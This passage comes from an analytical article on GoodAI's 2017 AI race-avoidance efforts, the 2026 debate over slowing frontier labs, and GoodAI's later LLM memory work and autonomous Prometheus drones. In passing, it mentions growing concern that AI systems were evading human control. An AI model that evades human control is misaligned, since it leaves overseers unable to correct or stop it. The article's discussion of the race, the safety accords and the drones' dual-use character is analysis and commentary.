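Worley wanted an industry body to supply that penalty, like those that oversee doctors and engineers. It could inspect laboratories, write fines into contracts, publicly shame cheats, have companies share discoveries and require them to shut down any general AI built in breach of the rules. He acknowledged that some of these measures might need a state to enforce them and that, since armies may be racing too, the body might need an intergovernmental partner such as the United Nations. A voluntary association also has little power over companies that never join, and a company that thinks it can win the race is the most likely to stay out.

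The judges concluded that no submission was a complete and robust solution to all the pitfalls. Rosa said that this stage was meant to collect a wide range of ideas, and that the next round would probably use concrete measures of success and test how robust the solutions were. GoodAI lists no such round among its results. The contest did lead to some publications and to a panel discussion that GoodAI arranged at the 2018 conference. GoodAI also forwarded the prizewinners an invitation from Yampolskiy to submit papers to a special journal issue.

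### The assumptions of 2017, nine years on

The Tokyo participants assumed that the world was in a race for better narrow AI, which was mostly a competition for talent. They expected a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race to self-improving general AI to begin at some point, "possibly 15 years" away (2032). They listed alternatives beside each assumption, so the assumptions were a starting point for discussion rather than a firm forecast.

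Recognition of a race came much sooner. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) already treated a race between the United States and China as a fact and predicted that it would intensify. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

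It is less clear that the winner will take all. Several American companies are still competing at the frontier, and their leaders have discussed slowing down together, which would be pointless if one already had a lead the others could not close. So far the race looks more like the co-evolutionary kind, though recursive self-improvement could change that.

Another assumption was that general AI would take a large, well-funded project with a lot of infrastructure. This has held up better than the alternative, that a small group might get there with a few key insights. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes computing power, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, as the main input of a leading laboratory. The need for so much computing power put a company as small as GoodAI at a disadvantage, but it helps anyone trying to guide the race. In 2017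 Rosa worried about unknown actors who would refuse to cooperate, and such actors would find it hard to stay unknown while running a huge data centre.

The view that people were a greater risk than AI has become a weaker reason for calm. People still decide whether to race, but the 2026 discussion about slowing down began with growing concern that AI systems were evading human control.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

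On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development so that safety could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. This was close to what GoodAI had hoped for in 2017. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

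The subscribers argue that customers get less for their money when the main rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, and that antitrust law forbids such agreements. They do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. These claims are only allegations, and public statements of support may not amount to an agreement. But the suit points to a problem that participants in the GoodAI workshops missed. They treated a lack of trust as the main obstacle to cooperation, but competition law can make cooperation risky even for rivals who trust each other.

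Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, since they could use it to collude. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

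On 29 September, with the government's help, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits but does not cover speed. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. In December the signatories agreed on deadlines, though none for the auditors to finish their work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December, and minimum standards for those controls by the end of January 2027.

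Afanasjeva and colleagues would call this low-stakes cooperation, and it may build trust as they hoped. So far, the companies have cooperated only on measures that let each of them keep its place in the race.

### The case for binding rules

Gan, an economist, modelled the effect of a common speed limit. In his model, laboratories compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of a catastrophe, so each gets the full benefit of its speed but bears only part of the risk. His starting figures come from a scenario in which three racing laboratories go from automating AI engineering to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 percent. If every laboratory instead kept racing but raised the share of its computing power spent on safety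 from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would still be 53.6 percent.

These numbers depend on the scenario and on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, so they are not predictions. The mechanism they illustrate is more important. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly. The White House accord does not slow the race in Gan's model, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

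Gan also found that complete openness would slow the laboratories to the coordinated pace. This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues, whose Oxford model deals with a different kind of openness. In that model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but keep their own technology to themselves, which makes a close race more tense. In Gan's model, laboratories publish their technology at once, so nobody can get ahead. He cautions that real releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

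A law would solve several of these problems. It would apply to companies that do not want to join, could carry penalties of the size Worley calculated, and would spare competitors a private deal that might be illegal. Even the subscribers who are suing say they do not object to regulation.

Judging by his 2017 texts, Rosa would probably reply that an overly strict law can be worse than none, because developers will evade it. The comparison with alcohol is weak here, since people can distil spirits in secret but a frontier data centre is too large to hide. His fear of overregulation also seems misplaced in the United States, where the federal government has so far preferred a voluntary accord. But he accepted that well-designed rules can help, and asked that they benefit all the actors they bind. A speed limit that applied equally to every laboratory might meet that condition, because none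 would fall behind the others by obeying it.

His better objection is about those outside the law's reach. An American speed limit would not bind Chinese laboratories, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. It also argues that racing makes it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. Team Human, a campaign that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described in *AISN #83* in October, therefore demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Rosa had raised the difficulty with such agreements in September 2017, when he questioned whether a ban on autonomous weapons was a good idea and asked, "What if our enemies don't follow the ban?"

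## From language-model agents to autonomous drones

When Rosa asked that question in 2017, GoodAI had no drones of its own. By late 2022 it was looking for uses for drones and had begun to build on large language models (LLMs) from other companies. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and can answer, reason and issue commands in words. GoodAI first used LLMs to control characters in a game, and three years later it used one to control a real drone.

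### Rosa's forecasts before and after ChatGPT

prg.ai published an interview titled *Marek Rosa* on 21 November 2022, nine days before ChatGPT appeared. Rosa said GoodAI was still at the beginning, working on the basic science of general AI. It had yet to show that its agents could learn any kind of task in an open-ended way. He gave no date for general AI.

He had been more specific about LLMs a month earlier, in a talk that GoodAI published as *The Future of AI in Games* (2022). He thought their biggest limitation was their lack of memory. An LLM starts afresh with each request, so other software has to supply anything it should remember. It also doesn't get better at a task by repeating it. He expected "something unexpected" in the next five or ten years, but did not say it would be general AI.

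ChatGPT made Rosa much more optimistic. On 4 January, in GoodAI's *CzechCrunch Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023), he called it "just a step before general AI". A day later, in GoodAI's *It writes essays, makes up jokes, draws* (2023), he said it still needed vision, control of tools, long-term memory and an agenda. In GoodAI's *The Tipping Point* (2023), he added that it would have to run in a loop so it could work on a task without waiting for the user.

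This was a good guide to what developers would add next. Leading models can now interpret images, operate software and work alone for hours. Whether that makes them general AI depends on the definition. Rosa's definition in his 2022 talk also required a system to set its own goals and keep improving itself.

In 2016, GoodAI hoped to reach its aims in as little as ten years, according to Radio Prague's *GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1*. In April 2023, Forbes asked Rosa whether he would meet the deadline. He replied that the plan was achievable, but "thanks to GPT systems that we didn't invent" (translated in GoodAI's *Forbes Interview with Marek Rosa*, 2023). In October 2024, Rosa (2024) still described GoodAI's mission as developing AGI "as fast as possible". July 2025 marked ten years since GoodAI launched as a company, and it has not announced a general AI.

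Rosa does not appear to have given a dated forecast since the Forbes interview. GoodAI's countdown clock was due to reach zero around 3 September 2026. In that day's *Marek's Dev Diary*, Rosa (2026) wrote about features for the game *Space Engineers 2*, such as electric cables and computer-controlled fighters.

Forbes also asked Rosa about the open letter of March 2023, which called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He considered calls to slow down "downright foolish". He argued that a six-month delay would solve nothing, and that training systems and testing them closely might make AI safe, but theoretical articles would not. He took job losses seriously, but thought AI was about as likely to kill everyone as a meteor was. He accepted some regulation, as long as it was not extreme.

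People do learn a lot about safety from working systems, but the letter would have let developers keep testing the ones they already had. Rosa also conceded that if there were billions of autonomous agents like GoodAI's, nobody would have a chance of controlling them.

### AI People

GoodAI's first large project with LLMs was the game *AI People*, which uses an LLM to generate its characters' behavior instead of scripting it as most games do. The game software writes a description of a character's personality, surroundings, past experiences and conversations. The LLM continues the story by a few sentences, and another program turns the continuation into actions that the game allows.

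Rosa gave Forbes an example with unscripted endings, in which a player tells a woman that her husband has kissed someone else. In one run she argues with her husband and hits him with a frying pan. In another, he could persuade her that the player made it up, and she would go after the player instead.

The method also produced odd mistakes. In Rosa's 2022 talk, a player asked a character called Petra for her gold ingot. She agreed, then threw honey at him. When he explained that he wanted the gold, she picked up the honey and threw it again. An LLM could also send a player to a river on an island that had no river.

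Rosa liked developing agents in games because such mistakes did little harm there. At worst, the player would think the AI was dumb or the game was broken, but "nobody's going to die". He saw the game as a gradual path to general AI, since its characters needed memory and planning too. He admitted to Forbes that making the game fun took some attention away from that goal, because GoodAI had to make the characters overreact.

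Cost was another problem. In 2022, GoodAI estimated that the LLM would cost $1 per player per hour, and Rosa thought this might rise to $10 if characters used it every few seconds. By November 2023, Rosa (2023) was describing characters whose LLM ran on the player's own computer, so GoodAI would not have to pay for each hour of play.

GoodAI also used *Space Engineers* as a test-bed in iv4XR, a European research project on agents that check virtual worlds for faults.

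### Giving an LLM a memory

In July 2023, GoodAI announced that it was now focusing on general-purpose LLM agents. The company had spent years looking for an AI that would keep learning after training, which an LLM could not do by itself. Adding a memory was a simple substitute. If a user explains how to write to a particular client, the agent can store the explanation and read it again next time, while the LLM stays the same.

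In *Introducing Charlie Mnemonic* (2024), Alloin, Hovorka and colleagues released a free, open-source assistant that worked this way. Charlie stored the user's messages, its own replies and the results of its actions. For each new request, it retrieved the relevant memories and added them to the prompt for its LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.

Charlie also combined new memories with old ones, which simple retrieval does not do. Suppose a user adds milk and eggs to a shopping list on Monday and removes the milk on Thursday. A search for "milk" will find both messages, but the assistant still has to work out that only the eggs are left.

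Charlie never deleted a memory, even a secret the user had told it by mistake. If the user told it to stop following an instruction, it would stop, but the instruction stayed in storage. The memories were on the user's computer, but GPT-4 ran elsewhere, so anything Charlie added to a request also went to OpenAI. Alloin and colleagues planned to use local LLMs later for full privacy.

Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, including Rosa, built a benchmark for this kind of memory in *Beyond Prompts* (2024). Most tests at the time gave an LLM one long prompt and a question about it. GoodAI's benchmark was a single long conversation that kept switching between tasks. The tester might mention a favourite colour, update a shopping list, tell a joke and then change the favourite colour, with trivia in between. Much later, it would ask what the favourite colour was.

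Every agent did 11 kinds of task three times each, and each kind was worth up to one point. The researchers spread the information for a task over a stretch of conversation between 2,000 and 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They tested several LLMs alone and with GoodAI's memory system, in which the LLM writes search queries, software fetches matching pieces of the conversation, and a small notepad always stays in view.

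| Agent | Tokens the LLM could read at once | Score at 2,000 tokens (out of 10) | Score at 120,000 tokens (out of 11) | Score at 500,000 tokens (out of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with memory | 8,000 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 turbo with memory | 16,384 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
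| Claude 3 Opus with memory | 16,384 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.1 |

Llama 3 gained the most from the memory. It could do most of the tasks one at a time, scoring 8.2 out of 11, but lost track when they were mixed together. The memory helped GPT-4 turbo and Claude 3 Opus only when the conversation was too long for them to read at once. At 120,000 tokens, they did better without it.

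Castillo-Bolado and colleagues concluded that LLMs with a short reading span and added memory did as well as or better than those with a longer span. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no added memory, scored higher at 500,000 tokens than every agent that had it. Its lead over the best of those agents was small enough to be due to chance, because each agent did each kind of task only three times. More repetitions would have been expensive, since the study had already cost about $7,200.

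GoodAI's memory system also beat two rival systems when all three used the same LLM. But GoodAI designed the test, so someone else needs to confirm the result.

The results in the table are from 2024, and developers have since replaced all the models tested. GoodAI's benchmark did not become the standard. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) names LongMemEval and LoCoMo as the two most widely used public tests of long-term conversational memory. LongMemEval also checks whether an assistant declines to answer when the user never gave it the information.

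### The small-laboratory bet

With Badger, GoodAI was betting that a small group could reach general AI through a few key insights, a possibility it had left open in 2017. In *Marek Rosa*, Rosa said the harshest criticism so far was that GoodAI had not proven its approach more efficient than the alternatives. He did not dispute this, but said experiments were planned and argued that researchers should choose projects because other people are not doing them. That makes sense for a small laboratory, which would probably lose if it competed directly with a large one, but other people can neglect an approach because it doesn't work.

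By April 2023, Rosa had spent his original $10 million on GoodAI and another $2–4 million. The company cost him about $2 million a year. In his 2022 talk he had cited estimates of $10–20 million for training GPT-3, released in 2020, so his original $10 million might just have paid for that one model. Leading laboratories now spend billions of dollars a year, and $1 billion would fund GoodAI for 500 years at its 2023 rate.

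Rosa explained in the same talk that a neural network improves with more data, more computing time or a larger size. A large budget makes all of these easier to buy. The bet has so far failed as an attempt to reach general AI through GoodAI's own insights, and Rosa came close to saying so when he credited systems that others had invented.

Rosa argued in his defence that LLMs let GoodAI do something useful that it could sell, and he told Forbes that this had been his "real goal" all along. Five months earlier, he had told prg.ai that he wanted more fundamental research and less applied research.

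The new plan was more realistic because a small company can rent an LLM that another company spent heavily to build, and add the abilities the LLM lacks. The risk is that the LLM's owner will add the same abilities, as Google partly did for memory by letting Gemini process a million tokens at once. Rosa also began looking for an investor to put in $10–20 million, and such an investor might press him to hurry.

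### How a Prometheus drone finds its way

GoodAI's first drones were for outdoor patrols. In *Collective intelligence in practice*, Rosa (2023) described a pilot project with a crime-prevention charity in Hout Bay, South Africa. The charity wanted to respond to residents' alerts and search wilderness areas with fewer skilled operators. According to GoodAI's *About Us*, the company also taught LLM agents to fly simulated drones by explaining the controls in ordinary language. GoodAI says that in December 2024 South Africa's aviation authority approved the company's control software for remote operations.

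Prometheus is a more ambitious project to build drones that work indoors without a pilot, GPS or a radio signal. Rosa (2025) reported in *Prometheus* that four engineers had built two working drones and a prototype charging dock in four months. He planned to turn the project into a company, GoodAI Swarm Robotics.

When a reader asked how a text-based LLM could fly a drone, Rosa explained that the LLM receives a goal and a text description of the camera's view, and replies with a command such as take_off() or move_to(x,y,z). A separate controller on the drone carries out the command, so the LLM never controls the motors. *AI People* works in much the same way, except that the game carries out the commands.

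The main example in GoodAI's *Prometheus* is a fire in a multi-story building, which GoodAI illustrates with an AI-generated video. Firefighters place the docks near the entrance and tell the drones to map the interior and search for people. The LLM issues take_off(). If the first description includes a corridor with a doorway on the left, the LLM might send move_to() with the doorway's coordinates. The controller then steers the drone there without hitting the frame. On the way, other software uses the camera images to extend a 3D map and locate the drone on it, so the drone doesn't need GPS. When the drone reaches the doorway, the LLM gets a new description and chooses the next move.

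If a drone finds someone, it marks the location on the map and the LLM reports it to the firefighters in words. The firefighters can change the plan at any time, for example by asking the drones to check a third-floor stairwell first. A drone with a low battery returns to its dock to recharge while the others continue.

The controller can keep a drone from hitting a wall, but it cannot check whether the LLM's decisions are good. If the description lists a person under a blanket as a heap of clothes, the LLM may report that the room is empty. Petra's mistake with the honey was harmless, but a similar one in a burning building could kill someone, so by moving to drones GoodAI has given up the safety margin that attracted Rosa to games.

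### What has flown so far

Much of that mission is still a plan. In November 2025, the prototypes could take off and land by themselves, map rooms, avoid obstacles and find the dock. An LLM had controlled a real drone but had coordinated several drones only in simulation. Flights were short, and glass and very narrow corridors caused trouble. GoodAI also lists heavy smoke as a limitation, a serious one for a drone meant to help at fires.

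Another reader pointed out that the LLM ran in the cloud, so it could not guide a drone that had lost its connection. Rosa replied that GoodAI was working on a smaller LLM that would run on the drone.

On 16 June 2026, GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype that "flies, explores, and scans on its own" without a pilot, GPS or a signal. GoodAI did not say where the LLM runs. Ordinary navigation software can explore and map a building, so the drone could do all this without an LLM on board. GoodAI writes on its project page that each drone runs a model on board, but the roadmap on the same page lists this under the last of three phases. The second phase includes flying several drones together in real buildings. GoodAI was still looking for fire brigades and other partners to try the drones.

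GoodAI promises to keep "a human in command, but not on the sticks". People set the goals and limits, and the drones fly themselves. Pilots are scarce, so this could make drones available to many more rescue teams. But people can change a drone's orders only while they have a connection to it. Without one, they have to rely on the orders they gave before take-off. That may be acceptable when a drone is mapping a cellar, but it would be far more dangerous if the drone carried a weapon.

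### "Who builds it and where"

Prometheus is dual-use, suited to both civilian and military purposes. GoodAI wants to start with rescue and industrial work, but it is open to defence uses that fit "European security and democratic values" and is looking for investors who specialise in defence. It justifies this by saying, "This tech will exist; the question is who builds it and where", and in June 2026 it added, "We'd rather it be us, here."

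Rosa warned about such technology in 2017. A week after 116 companies signed an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, he told the technology magazine Red Herring that someone could fit cheap, intelligent drones with explosives, produce millions of them and send them to find and destroy targets. GoodAI is now working on cheap drones that search by themselves, though it has not announced an armed one. In the same interview, Rosa used an early form of the new argument. He said that the "good guys" should work hard on both general AI and its safety, without needless delay, so that "some villain" would not succeed first.

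The argument is more convincing for drones than it was for general AI. Autonomous drones already exist, and no single company could stop their development by declining to take part. An army that jams radio signals can disable drones that need a pilot, so Europe would have good reason to want ones that don't. It would also have good reason to avoid depending on a foreign supplier who might cut it off. Coming second is still useful, because a European drone can defend Europe even if someone else built one earlier. If the drones work, fewer firefighters will also have to enter burning buildings without knowing what is inside.

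But, like Rosa's case for hurrying towards general AI, the argument works equally well for every rival, and a founder in California or Shenzhen could make it about their own location. If they all act on it, they speed up the competition that each of them called inevitable. They also can't use it to decide when to slow down or which customers to refuse. Rosa does not appear to have answered this objection.

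He could answer part of it by accepting limits that a careless rival would not. GoodAI already promises to publish performance figures and share how its drones fail. However, its Prometheus page doesn't name any military use it would turn down. The company also plans to license its software to other drone makers and let outside developers build on it. GoodAI has not yet said which buyers it would refuse, which should matter if it matters who builds the technology and where.
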